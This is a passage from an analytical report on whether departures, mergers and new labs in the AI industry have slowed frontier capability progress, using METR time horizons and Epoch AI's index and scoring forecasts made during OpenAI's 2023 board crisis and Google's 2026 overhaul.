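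These scores are evidence against the argument, popular when investors funded many of the neolabs, that compute was becoming abundant and talent was the new bottleneck. The venture capital firm Sequoia made this argument in mid-2025 in *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*. It has since invested in Ineffable, so it has a financial interest in the argument being true. Neolabs do have one advantage in compute, because they have few or no customers and can use most of their chips for research.

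A neolab with a low score can still be useful to the field. Silver thinks AI should learn from its own experience instead of from human data, and LeCun rejects language models as a route to human-level AI. Under Nelson's model of parallel research, their companies are useful insurance in case the large labs are all pursuing the wrong approach. An index of text-based tests would hardly reflect their progress. Thinking Machines and Reflection have so far built language models similar to other labs', so more of their work duplicates what larger labs have already done.

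Both companies let anyone download the models they have released, which makes some of that duplication useful. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, whose looped design resembles the recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. It scored only 20, but outside researchers can study how it works, which they can't do with Astra.

### When researchers go back

Many of the researchers who leave for new labs don't stay there. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered staff at Thinking Machines pay packages that reportedly reached more than $1 billion over several years, and at first nobody accepted. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, joined Meta a few months later. In January 2026, the co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. In July, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave. The Information reported that she was returning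 to OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself. Daniel Gross, the chief executive of SSI, also left for Meta.

Neolabs have trouble keeping people because they can't match the cash that large companies pay, and their own shares may take years to become worth anything, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Google and Meta offer shares that employees can sometimes sell within months. A former OpenAI researcher said that some staff had also been frustrated with the direction of Thinking Machines' products, though this had improved.

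Researchers who return to OpenAI don't necessarily restore what its research lost. Zoph had been a vice-president of research there, but when he came back OpenAI put him under Fidji Simo, who ran its products, and had Metz and Schoenholz report to him. The former researcher suspected that Simo wanted to make it harder for Thinking Machines to raise money. If so, rehiring them may have hurt a competitor more than it helped OpenAI build better models.

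Large companies also take on whole teams, as Google did with part of Shazeer's start-up and Nvidia with Essential AI. The team's members keep working together, but the start-up they leave may have little left except its code and its investors' money.

Heath (2026) reports in *The AI frontier is closing* that people at a meeting of AI researchers in San Francisco that summer were worried about talent, compute and data pooling in a few closed labs. Such pooling is nearly the opposite of talent dispersal. A forecaster who counts headlines about departures would miss it, because Zoph's move to a neolab and his return 16 months later would count as two shocks, even though he ended up back at the lab he had left.

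### Famous names and fair comparisons

By July 2026, xAI had lost every co-founder except Musk, and its best model scored 54. Meta had hired some of the most expensive researchers in the world, and its best model scored 51. Both companies had huge clusters of chips. Thinking Machines had several of OpenAI's former leaders but much less compute, and its first model scored 41. Compute seems to have mattered more than famous researchers for getting close to the frontier.

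Moonshot complicates this explanation, because it beat both Meta and xAI that month despite being a young start-up with a far smaller budget than Meta's. Good researchers were presumably a large part of the reason, though they are little known outside China. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of famous researchers than about the value of talent.

The new labs have also had little time to catch up. Anthropic needed about three years to catch up with OpenAI, and it started when training a leading model cost much less. SSI won't be three years old until June 2027, and Thinking Machines until February 2028. It would be too early to judge either lab by its 2026 models, because Anthropic had released nothing at a similar age.

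Well-known cases are also a biased sample. The neolabs that attract attention have famous founders and have mostly raised at least $1 billion, so a typical group of people leaving a lab probably achieves less. But lists of neolabs usually leave out companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose founders didn't come from a famous American lab, and this makes new labs look less capable of reaching the frontier than they are. Meta and xAI drew attention partly because they were in trouble, and we rarely hear about a lab that loses several senior researchers and still releases its next model on time.

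## Capability trends: whether past upheavals show in the data

A single lab's record can't show whether AI as a whole slowed down, because other labs may gain what that lab loses. Measures of the frontier avoid this problem. If organisational shocks held back the whole field, the best available model should have improved more slowly after the largest shocks.

### Two measures of the frontier

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that links the model's chance of success to the time $t$ that a human needs:

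$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

The exponent $b$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon $h$ is the task length $t$ at which that chance is one half. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

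In January, METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. But METR is running out of tasks that the best models can't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The horizon is therefore useful for studying the shocks of 2023 and 2024, but hardly for those of summer 2026. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

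Epoch AI's capability index combined nearly 40 tests when it launched. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Among earlier kinds of model, it rose by 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth rose from about 8 points a year to 15, and dated the change to April 2024. It also found that METR's time horizon had sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. Three of the four had sped up, and the curve that predicted them best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside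 tools, showed no speed-up. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### Growth before and after the largest shocks

The table compares the dates of four shocks with the best score that any released model had reached on Epoch AI's index.

| Shock | Best score then | Rise in the year before | Rise in the year after | Rise in the second year |
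|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google merges its labs, April 2023 | 126 | no reliable data | 1 | 19 |
| OpenAI fires Altman, 17 November 2023 | 126 | no reliable data | 10 | 14 |
| Sutskever leaves OpenAI, 14 May 2024 | 129 | 3 | 18 | 15 |
| Google's overhaul, 5 August 2026 | 162 | 15 | not yet known | not yet known |

GPT-4's long lead explains most of the pattern in these numbers, so they shouldn't be read as showing that a merger stops progress for a year or that losing a chief scientist makes it six times faster. GPT-4 was so far ahead when it came out in March 2023 that no model beat its score for nearly a year, and eight months of that had passed before OpenAI's board fired Altman. METR's horizon was also flat, at about three and a half minutes for both the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the November version, which OpenAI released shortly before the crisis.

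Growth in the time horizon sped up after the crisis, and again while OpenAI was losing its leaders in 2024. The speed-up came from reasoning models, which OpenAI had started working on before the crisis, so it doesn't mean that the departures helped. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the horizon's doubling time as about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These figures show no sign of a slowdown, although a new method could easily have hidden one.

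If harm takes 14 to 18 months to appear, any harm from the 2024 departures should have shown up between July 2025 and March 2026. There is one faint sign of it. GPT-5 Pro took first place in October 2025 with a score about two points, or just under two months of progress, below the trend line that Epoch AI has since fitted. Even if the departures caused the whole dip, the frontier had recovered by December, when GPT-5.2 Pro was back on the line. The dip may also be chance, because GPT-5 Pro's score was inside Epoch AI's 90% range for a leading model at that date. Between October and December, METR judged another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be an "on-trend improvement".

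The index rates OpenAI's models more highly than some of the company's former staff did. OpenAI had the top score for all but 39 days between the release of its first reasoning models and June 2026. The former employee who thought Google and Anthropic had stronger models by the end of 2025 may have been judging by performance in coding or everyday use, which a combined score can miss.

The data on the Google exits of 2026 mostly show what happened before them. Google's best score on the index was 154.6 in February 2026, and none of its models beat that until Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1 on 13 August, eight days after the overhaul. Google must have trained that model before Kavukcuoglu took over, so the change in leadership can't have caused either the gap of nearly six months or the improvement that ended it.

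The frontier as a whole also paused that summer, as no model up to mid-August beat the score that Claude Fable 5 had set on 9 June. Google was too far behind to have caused this, and two-month pauses are common in the series. By autumn the frontier was advancing again on the Artificial Analysis index, where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place before Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November. Growth therefore seems to have held up after the Google exits, though there are only four months of data.

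### How large a slowdown would have to be

These comparisons would miss most of the slowdowns that the earlier models predict. Suppose the best model has a horizon of four hours and the horizon doubles every four months. Six months later it should be

$$4 \times 2^{6/4} = 11.3 \text{ hours.}$$

If a shock slows the whole frontier by 10% for those six months, the horizon grows by 1.35 doublings instead of 1.5 and reaches 10.2 hours. That is about 10% lower than it would have been without the shock, and puts the frontier 18 days behind. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. With errors of that size, a model would have to be nearly five months late before its range excluded the horizon expected without the delay.

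The ranges for individual models exaggerate the problem a little, because METR gives every model the same tasks and some of the errors cancel out when we compare models. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, using more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than the individual horizons, but a change of nearly 10% in the doubling time is still as large as the slowdown in the example.

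METR caused a bigger shift in January 2026 when it added and removed tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. A forecaster who saw a change that large after a walkout might attribute it to the walkout.

The 2024 data are also hard to interpret because the time horizon could have grown quickly that year even if research had slowed somewhat. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's models went from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 to about 40 with o1, mostly within that easier range.

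Epoch AI's index uses a different scale but is also too imprecise to show small slowdowns. A 10% slowdown over six months would leave it 0.7 of a point lower than otherwise, whereas the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide. In August 2026, the frontier would have had to fall nearly three months behind its trend to leave the range that Epoch AI expected. In the earlier example of several labs, general AI arrived an average of 24 days later when the likely leader lost the best tenth of its researchers. A 24-day delay at the frontier would lower the index by about 0.9 of a point, which is too little to detect.

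The series can rule out a very large effect. If OpenAI's departures had halved the frontier's pace for a year, the best score would have ended up seven points below the trend line. The departures could explain at most the two-point dip of October 2025, unless they also slowed progress evenly across the whole period, which would have lowered the trend line itself.

### How quickly rivals catch up

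The index is more informative about how long a lead lasts. The leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. In nearly half of those changes, a lab, usually OpenAI, replaced its own model. In the other nine, the lead passed from one lab to another, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A useful measure for judging shocks is how long a different lab took to match each leading model's score. For GPT-4, this took 352 days. For the 16 models that took the lead from February 2024 to April 2026, the median on Epoch AI's scores was about 90 days, with a range from 16 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 216 for OpenAI's o3. If a leading lab had vanished just after releasing its best model, other labs would typically have needed about three months to match it. That is longer than the seven weeks a typical model stays on top, because the seven-week figure includes cases where a lab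 overtakes its own model. The o3 figure overstates rivals' lag a little, since xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 of a point after 12 weeks.

DeepSeek, a lab outside the usual leaders, was the first to match o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models. It did so after about four months, so the method spread quickly.

By mid-August 2026, the labs had drawn further apart. OpenAI was less than one point behind Anthropic, a difference too small for the index to show which was ahead. Moonshot and Google were more than five points behind, or about four and a half months at the usual rate of progress. xAI was more than five months behind and Meta more than six. After a shock at Anthropic alone, OpenAI would have carried on at nearly the same level, but a shock that stopped both would have left a much bigger gap, at least until Gemini 4 came out.

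This evidence covers only released models, and labs often keep their strongest ones internal. METR found that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8 times), but as Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. A 10% slowdown could certainly go unnoticed too. A lab in trouble could also release a model it had been holding back, so outsiders would see progress while its research was slowing.

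Benchmark scores can also rise faster than practical ability. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a time horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, much shorter than the 12 hours METR estimated for a model released that February. If a lab lost people who were good at messy, hard-to-score problems, benchmarks might therefore not show the effect for a long time.

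### Whether the trend already includes the shocks

These trends cover a period of upheaval. Between September 2024 and June 2026, several of OpenAI's leaders and all of xAI's remaining co-founders left, and Meta bought a new lab. The measured rate of 14 points a year already includes any slowdown those events caused. A forecaster who extends the trend and then subtracts something for the next resignation therefore counts the same kind of loss twice.

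Suppose shocks delay frontier progress by one month in a normal year. The best score would then rise by about 15.3 points a year without shocks, compared with 14 with the usual number. If next year's shocks do twice the usual damage, the score would rise by about 12.7 points, so a forecaster should subtract 1.3 points from the trend, or a little over a month of progress. An ordinary year needs no adjustment because the trend already includes the usual shocks. In a year when nobody important leaves, progress should be slightly faster than the trend, an adjustment that forecasters rarely seem to consider.

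This is a good argument against reacting to most headlines, but it holds only if any damage already shows in the data. If shocks take 14 to 18 months to show, a trend line ending in June 2026 fully reflects only those from before the end of 2024. Meta's hiring drive and most of xAI's losses came later. The line also can't show the effect of an event that has never happened, such as a leading lab permanently losing nearly all its staff, as OpenAI nearly did in 2023.

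The trend also depends on competition. Over the period it covers, three labs kept trading the lead and others followed within months. If two of them merged, or one stopped training frontier models, the same walkout would do more damage than it did in 2024 because fewer rivals would be close enough to keep up the pace of progress.

The trend also formed while shocks mostly hit one lab at a time. A government order, a chip shortage or an agreed slowdown would affect several labs at once, and the delay to the frontier would then depend on how far behind the nearest unaffected lab was. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped for six months in August 2026, that lab would have been Moonshot or Google, over four months behind. No resignation has had a comparable effect. The labs' talks about slowing down are therefore a better reason to forecast a break from the trend than any one person's exit.

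Finally, old trends mislead if research starts to depend on something new. METR thinks AI assistance now explains most of Anthropic's speed-up. A hiring spree may have helped start the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted, Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. The median answer to a separate question about their team's compute was 30%.

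Under the Cobb-Douglas formula used for the example lab, a team that considers those two losses equally bad treats compute as about 1.4 times as important as headcount, whereas the example lab assumed a factor of two. These are survey answers, and researchers who imagined losing 40% of their colleagues probably didn't picture losing the best 40%. But the answers suggest that a lab could now suffer more from losing access to its own AI agents, for instance during a security lockdown, than from a walkout larger than any frontier lab has had. The trend up to 2024 contains no shock of that kind, because agents weren't yet useful enough for their loss to slow a lab much.

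## How forecasters have treated shocks, and how their calls turned out

A trend line is little help in the week of a shock, when nobody knows who will leave or where they will go. Forecasters made public predictions in two such weeks, after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and after Google's overhaul in August 2026, and we can now check many of them.

### An argument that lasted 36 hours

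On 20 November 2023, three days after Altman's firing, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI group there. Most of OpenAI's staff seemed ready to follow. On LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that this was good news. He debated it with another forum member in *Dialogue on the Claim* (2023).

Wentworth argued that the firing had reduced existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes a permanent catastrophe for humanity, mainly because he thought it would delay general AI. He expected the people keenest to race towards general AI to leave for Microsoft, where bureaucracy would make them far less productive. He expected what remained of OpenAI to either close or concentrate on safety research, which would take the arguably leading lab out of the race. He thought that within a year Microsoft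 would matter as little to the race as Meta did at the time.

Wentworth's partner expected Microsoft to produce new GPT models at least as fast as OpenAI had. The partner argued that Altman seemed competent enough to cut through the bureaucracy, and that Microsoft had plenty of money and fewer people urging restraint. Microsoft would also have to treat Altman well, because he could take his followers elsewhere. The partner cited LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft had bought and reportedly let run fairly independently. Wentworth replied that LinkedIn had peaked just before Microsoft bought it, and the partner conceded that this example supported Wentworth's view. They agreed that they mainly disagreed about how productive OpenAI's former staff would be at Microsoft.

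Neither of them seriously considered that the staff might not move to Microsoft. Altman returned to OpenAI two days after Microsoft's announcement, and Wentworth added a note 36 hours after the dialogue: "Well that model sure got downweighted quickly." His view of Microsoft may have been right, but it wasn't tested because the staff didn't move.

Some commenters on the dialogue expected a break-up of OpenAI to shorten timelines. One argued that other labs lacked know-how, not compute, because any rich company could buy chips and yet nobody had matched GPT-4. They thought a break-up would spread OpenAI's know-how to more labs. Another replied that GPT-4 had also used more training compute than any other model, so chips might explain its lead. A third cited Falcon 180B, an open model that was much worse than Anthropic's Claude 2 even though Epoch AI estimated that it had used nearly as much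 compute.

Others expected little change, arguing that Anthropic might not have been behind OpenAI and that DeepMind already belonged to a large company. One commenter thought that if Microsoft ruined the team's productivity, a start-up would hire some of the team and fill the gap. Someone who worked at GitHub said that Microsoft had largely let GitHub keep its culture.

In a poll attached to the dialogue, 31 people disagreed with Wentworth's claim and 3 agreed. The poll question was about existential risk, so we can't tell from it how many of them expected shorter timelines. Some may have been more worried about the reputation of AI safety advocates, which took up much of the dialogue.

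Wentworth didn't say how many months he thought the world had gained, but the forecaster's rule from earlier gives a rough figure. Suppose OpenAI had a 40% chance of building general AI first and a lead of 352 days, the time other labs took to match GPT-4. If OpenAI had dropped out completely, general AI would have arrived about four and a half months later on average. But one commenter pointed out that Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave Altman a 75% chance of returning, which reduces the expected delay to about five weeks. The delay would have been somewhat longer if rivals relied on OpenAI for new ideas. Even someone who fully accepted Wentworth's view of Microsoft should therefore have moved their timeline only slightly that day.

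### What the markets priced

People also bet real money on the crisis on Polymarket, where a share in an outcome pays a dollar if it happens. On 20 November, a share in Altman's return by the end of the year traded at 10 cents, implying a 10% chance, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023). The price had fallen the day before, on news that OpenAI had made Emmett Shear its interim chief executive.

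A day later, the price was 55 cents, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023). In between, it had dropped to 18 cents and risen again as reports came out about the staff revolt and new talks. Traders gave Shear a 68% chance of still running OpenAI at the end of the week. OpenAI announced Altman's return the next day.

These prices followed the headlines closely and did little to predict what would happen next. The market was also small. By the time of the announcement, traders had bet just over $275,000 on Altman's return, according to CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023).

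Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy, opened questions about a possible break-up of OpenAI. In *Will OpenAI have fewer than the following numbers of employees before January*, RyanBeck (2023) asked whether the company's staff would fall below 600, 300 or 100 by the new year. None of these happened. Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* (2023), which covered the period up to 2025 and also counted joining a competitor as a yes, resolved to no. We have no usable record of the probabilities forecasters gave in the first days, so we can't score those early forecasts.

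The same problem affects the two questions that matter most here, because there is no usable record of whether the forecasts on either one moved during the board crisis. In March 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in about ten years (Leong, 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*). The question defined general AI as an AI that could pass a set of tests, including a long conversation with a sceptical judge and the assembly of a model car. On the other question, *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), the last forecast put the announcement on 14 August 2025, a week after the true date.

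A small change in the published date wouldn't have told us much anyway. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, but a question that *n* people have answered needs roughly $\sqrt{n}$ new forecasts before its headline figure changes substantially. For the GPT-5 question, which eventually had about 1,200 forecasters, that would be about 35 new forecasts. The published date might therefore not have changed during a five-day crisis, even if many forecasters had changed their minds.

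The prediction market that came closest to measuring the crisis's effect on AI was Vollmer's *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?* (2023), on Manifold. It stood at 20% in 2024, after trades by more than 500 people. One trader thought the firing might have led to more racing, or even another lab, but also to more outside checks. Another thought that commercial pressure was steering OpenAI away from ever-larger models and towards useful features. The market would be settled by a poll of people whose judgement Vollmer trusted, so traders were predicting those people's opinion about risk, and risk can fall even when general AI comes sooner.

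Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) describes a related problem with the markets on why the board had fired Altman. Users added so many overlapping answers to one market that its graph became meaningless. A market on how far a shock had moved the date of general AI would be even harder to settle, because nobody can observe when general AI would have arrived without the shock.

Forecasters can predict who will leave a lab much more easily than how much research the lab will lose as a result. In March 2024, Gwern's *An OA update* (2024) gave Sutskever a 90% chance and Murati a 75% chance of leaving OpenAI or losing influence there by the end of the year. Both left. Three months earlier, Astral Codex Ten had reported that markets expected Sutskever to stay. Gwern had noticed signs that Altman was winning a power struggle, which helps predict who will leave.

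### How many people would have to leave

In 2026, Terence Coelho asked LessWrong users how many of the best researchers at the top labs would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier progress over the next year. He asked them to assume they knew exactly who those researchers were and that the labs could hire replacements immediately.

One user estimated that losing between 25 and 1,000 people would halve progress, with 75% confidence, but admitted to having no relevant knowledge and poor calibration. The user guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would soon employ about 25,000 people between them. The best 1% would be 250 people, and losing the top 100 might be enough to halve progress. The user then lowered the bottom of the range from 100 to 25, reasoning that a few people matter much more than the rest.

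The user then read that 50 of OpenAI's top staff had left, and thought this could plausibly have halved OpenAI's speed. That made 25 people seem too few to halve the speed of several labs, so the user raised the bottom of the range back to 100. OpenAI's record and the capability data don't support such a large effect.

The range is wide because nobody has measured how unequal researchers' contributions are or how far compute can make up for lost researchers. Coelho suggested assuming that there are 10,000 researchers and that the best fifth do 80% of the work. If contributions follow a Pareto distribution, in which the same inequality repeats among the people at the top, then the best 67 researchers do half of the work. If progress is proportional to work done, losing those 67 would halve progress.

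The answer is very different if research speed is proportional to $L^{0.25}$, as in the earlier example lab. Labour would then have to fall to a sixteenth of its previous level to halve the speed, since $(1/16)^{0.25} = 1/2$. The best 6,300 of the 10,000 researchers would have to leave, or about 5,900 if we use the AI Futures Model's spread of research taste instead of Coelho's.

So for the same 10,000 people, the answer could be 67 or about 6,000, and replacement hiring would raise both figures. The user's guess assumes that progress depends mostly on a few exceptional people and that compute does little to make up for losing them. The larger figures are probably too high, because they ignore how much the best researchers direct everyone else. If the best 67 choose most of the field's experiments, losing them would do far more damage than the formula implies.

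### Zero odds for Google

Axios called Google's August 2026 overhaul the biggest change of AI executives since Altman's brief removal. Kan and colleagues drew the most extreme conclusion, writing that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero".

They treated the overhaul partly as evidence about Gemini 4, reasoning that people who were excited about the model would not have behaved this way. This is sensible, because departures can reveal problems inside a lab without causing them. But people who leave to found a company may have other reasons for going, and a lab's bosses may replace its leaders because of the last model, whatever they think of the next one.

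Kan and colleagues considered whether a new team might improve Google's odds, since the old leaders had little chance of catching up. They dismissed the idea because they mainly blamed Google's culture.

FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era*, published on the day of the overhaul, gave dates and probabilities. It argued that people were overestimating the harm from losing talent and underestimating Google's lag, which it put at about 12 months. The table shows how the two sets of forecasts had turned out by early December.

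| Forecast | Made (2026) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues: Meta and xAI will probably pass Google by the end of the year | July | both were ahead in August; both were behind in November |
| Kan and colleagues: zero odds of Google reaching the state of the art again | August | Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in late October |
| FutureSearch: Gemini 3.5 Pro comes out around 1 July, with an 80% range ending on 6 August | June | Google cancelled it |
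| FutureSearch: Gemini 4 is generally available on 15 June 2027 (80% range March 2027 to February 2028) | August | 13 October 2026 |
| FutureSearch: 64% chance that Gemini 4 reaches the index's top five before 2028 | August | it did so in late October |
| FutureSearch: Gemini tops the index in November 2027 (80% range February 2027 to after 2028) | October | late October 2026 |

The claim of zero odds failed within 12 weeks, judged by Artificial Analysis' ranking. That is a fair test because Kan and colleagues had used the ranking to show how far Google had fallen. They could have made nearly the same argument with odds of 5%. Supporters of the claim could reply that a one-point lead on one index, held for less than three weeks, isn't the state of the art, especially when Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models in-house.

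FutureSearch's worst miss was the release date of Gemini 4. Google had begun the main training run in late July. FutureSearch reasoned that such runs take at least a hundred days, that later training adds months and that a federal review adds 30 days. It also noted that OpenAI had finished the main training of GPT-6 in March and still hadn't released it. The writer thought the forecast date looked late and ran the forecast again, this time including the point that labs often start the later training before the main run ends. The date barely changed.

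GPT-6 Astra was out by September, and Gemini 4 followed in October, five months before the start of FutureSearch's 80% range. FutureSearch hadn't anticipated that Google would release an early version and improve it later. People in the industry who expected Gemini 4 in November or December were much closer.

FutureSearch seems to have given too much weight to Google's latest model each time. Its June forecast for Gemini 3.5 Pro was too optimistic, and after that model failed, it became too pessimistic about Gemini 4. When Argon, the first version of Gemini 4, debuted in ninth place, FutureSearch gave Google only a 10% chance of topping the index before 20 February 2027, but Google topped it about two weeks later.

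FutureSearch's forecast that Gemini 4 would reach the top five did better. FutureSearch multiplied a 90% chance of release by a 72% chance of reaching the top five once released, which gives 65%. It then subtracted one percentage point to be consistent with its estimate of how much the loss of leaders would slow Google. It had also counted these departures among the risks behind the 72%, so they lowered the forecast by more than one point in total, but FutureSearch didn't say by how much.

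Gemini 4's success doesn't show that this allowance was right, because Dean and Vinyals had worked on the model before they left.

FutureSearch also relied on a statistical comparison by Mike Frantzen, which covered 157 frontier model releases and 171 personnel moves. Labs with more senior departures went on to build better models than similar labs with fewer. Frantzen's explanation is that everyone recruits from the most successful labs. The comparison is a good reason not to lower expectations for a lab every time a well-known person leaves, but it doesn't show how well the same lab would have done if those people had stayed.

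### When a new lab might reach the frontier

FutureSearch also forecast when each of the six neolabs described earlier would first have a frontier model. It defined having a frontier model as placing in the top five of a recognised index. For a lab that releases nothing, credible reporting and independent experts would have to put its model at that level.

| Neolab | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
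|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | November 2027 | April 2031 | July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | June 2028 | October 2031 | never |
| Thinking Machines | July 2028 | January 2032 | June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | August 2029 | October 2036 | never |
| Discovery Loop | June 2029 | January 2038 | never |
| AMI Labs | September 2030 | June 2039 | never |

It is too early to judge any of these dates. The models that Reflection and Thinking Machines have released score low, which fits the forecasts but would also fit much later dates.

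The medians also make a new competitor look further away than it is. By the end of August 2029, five of the six labs each have at least a 10% chance of having reached the frontier. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one had done so would be at least $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. If shared obstacles, such as a shortage of chips, held them all back, the probability could be as low as Safe Superintelligence's chance alone. A forecaster estimating when the field will gain another serious lab should combine the six forecasts, because the earliest arrival matters most.

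FutureSearch doesn't expect the neolabs to have much direct effect on the date of general AI. It forecasts superhuman AI around 2031 and thinks OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any neolab has anything serious. By that reasoning, Sutskever founding a company matters mainly to the extent that his absence slows OpenAI.

Forecasters on Metaculus were less sure that established labs would stay ahead. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024), they gave a 49% chance that at most one new lab would become a leader within two years of its founding, and so about an even chance that two or more would. Safe Superintelligence and Reflection are now more than two years old and have not released a leading model. Thinking Machines has until February 2027.

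### Which timelines allow for upheaval

Most published timelines for general AI have no separate allowance for trouble at the labs. The AI Futures Model comes closest, because it projects how much labour and compute the leading AI project will have. Its creators once lowered those projections, and that change alone delayed the model's forecast for the full automation of coding by about a year. They were correcting their general expectations about growth and didn't mention trouble at any particular lab, but a forecaster could represent a walkout by lowering the same projections.

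The model's creators don't mention upheaval in their personal adjustments to its forecast either. One moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. Another added a year and listed the news that would change the forecast. The list included benchmark results, AI companies' revenue and better measurements of how much AI speeds up coding, but not departures.

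METR's and Epoch AI's trend lines implicitly include the usual number of shocks. Kwa's model assumes smooth growth in staff and compute. Individual Metaculus forecasters may have considered lab upheaval, but their combined forecast date doesn't show whether they did.

FutureSearch does make an explicit adjustment, but only to one lab's place on an index. It also forecasts departures separately. In August, it expected one of the roughly 15 most senior leaders still at DeepMind to leave within six months, with a range from none to four. Forecasters can use that estimate to judge how much turnover to treat as normal. Six departures by February 2027 would be a reason to revisit the forecast, but a single departure would not.

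None of these forecasters made a lasting, quantified change to their date for general AI in response to a shock. Wentworth thought timelines had lengthened but gave no figure, and soon abandoned the idea. When he asked his partner how much the weekend's events had raised the chance of disaster, the partner declined to give a number that would have been largely made up.

That was honest, but it included no prediction that could be scored. FutureSearch's dates for Gemini 4 were badly wrong, but they are still more useful than most of what people wrote in either week, because anyone can see how wrong they were and look for the reason.

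Forecasters can reasonably rely on trends to account for ordinary departures, but not for a mass walkout, because no trend includes one. They could say in advance how far they would move their date for general AI if a leading lab lost most of its researchers. They would then have a figure ready if it happened, when the news would be changing by the hour.

### Mistakes that recur

Many forecasters treated announcements as if they had already come true. During the board crisis, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Three Interesting Predictions on How the OpenAI Crisis Will Impact the Future* declared existing projections for 2024 obsolete, although it warned that the situation was very unstable. It soon added a note that Altman was back. An announcement made during a negotiation can be a bargaining move. Microsoft's offer, for example, gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go, which made their threat to leave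 more believable and so made them less likely to have to carry it out.

Product announcements caused a similar error in 2026. Google said its next major model would arrive in June, and FutureSearch's forecast put the release only slightly later. Companies know more about their plans than outsiders do, but they also announce dates they only hope to meet.

Forecasters also confused a lab's rank with the state of the frontier. Rank can depend on how a leaderboard counts models. Artificial Analysis lists a model several times if it has several reasoning-length settings, so versions of two or three models can fill the top five places. FutureSearch pointed out that Gemini 4 might therefore have to be the best or second-best model in the world to reach the top five.

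A lab's rank can change dramatically while the best available score barely changes. Between Argon's debut and Carbon's, Google rose from ninth place to first. If Kan and colleagues had been right and Google had never caught up, the best score available that week would have been one point lower. Their forecast therefore had very little bearing on when general AI will arrive, though it mattered a great deal to Google's investors.

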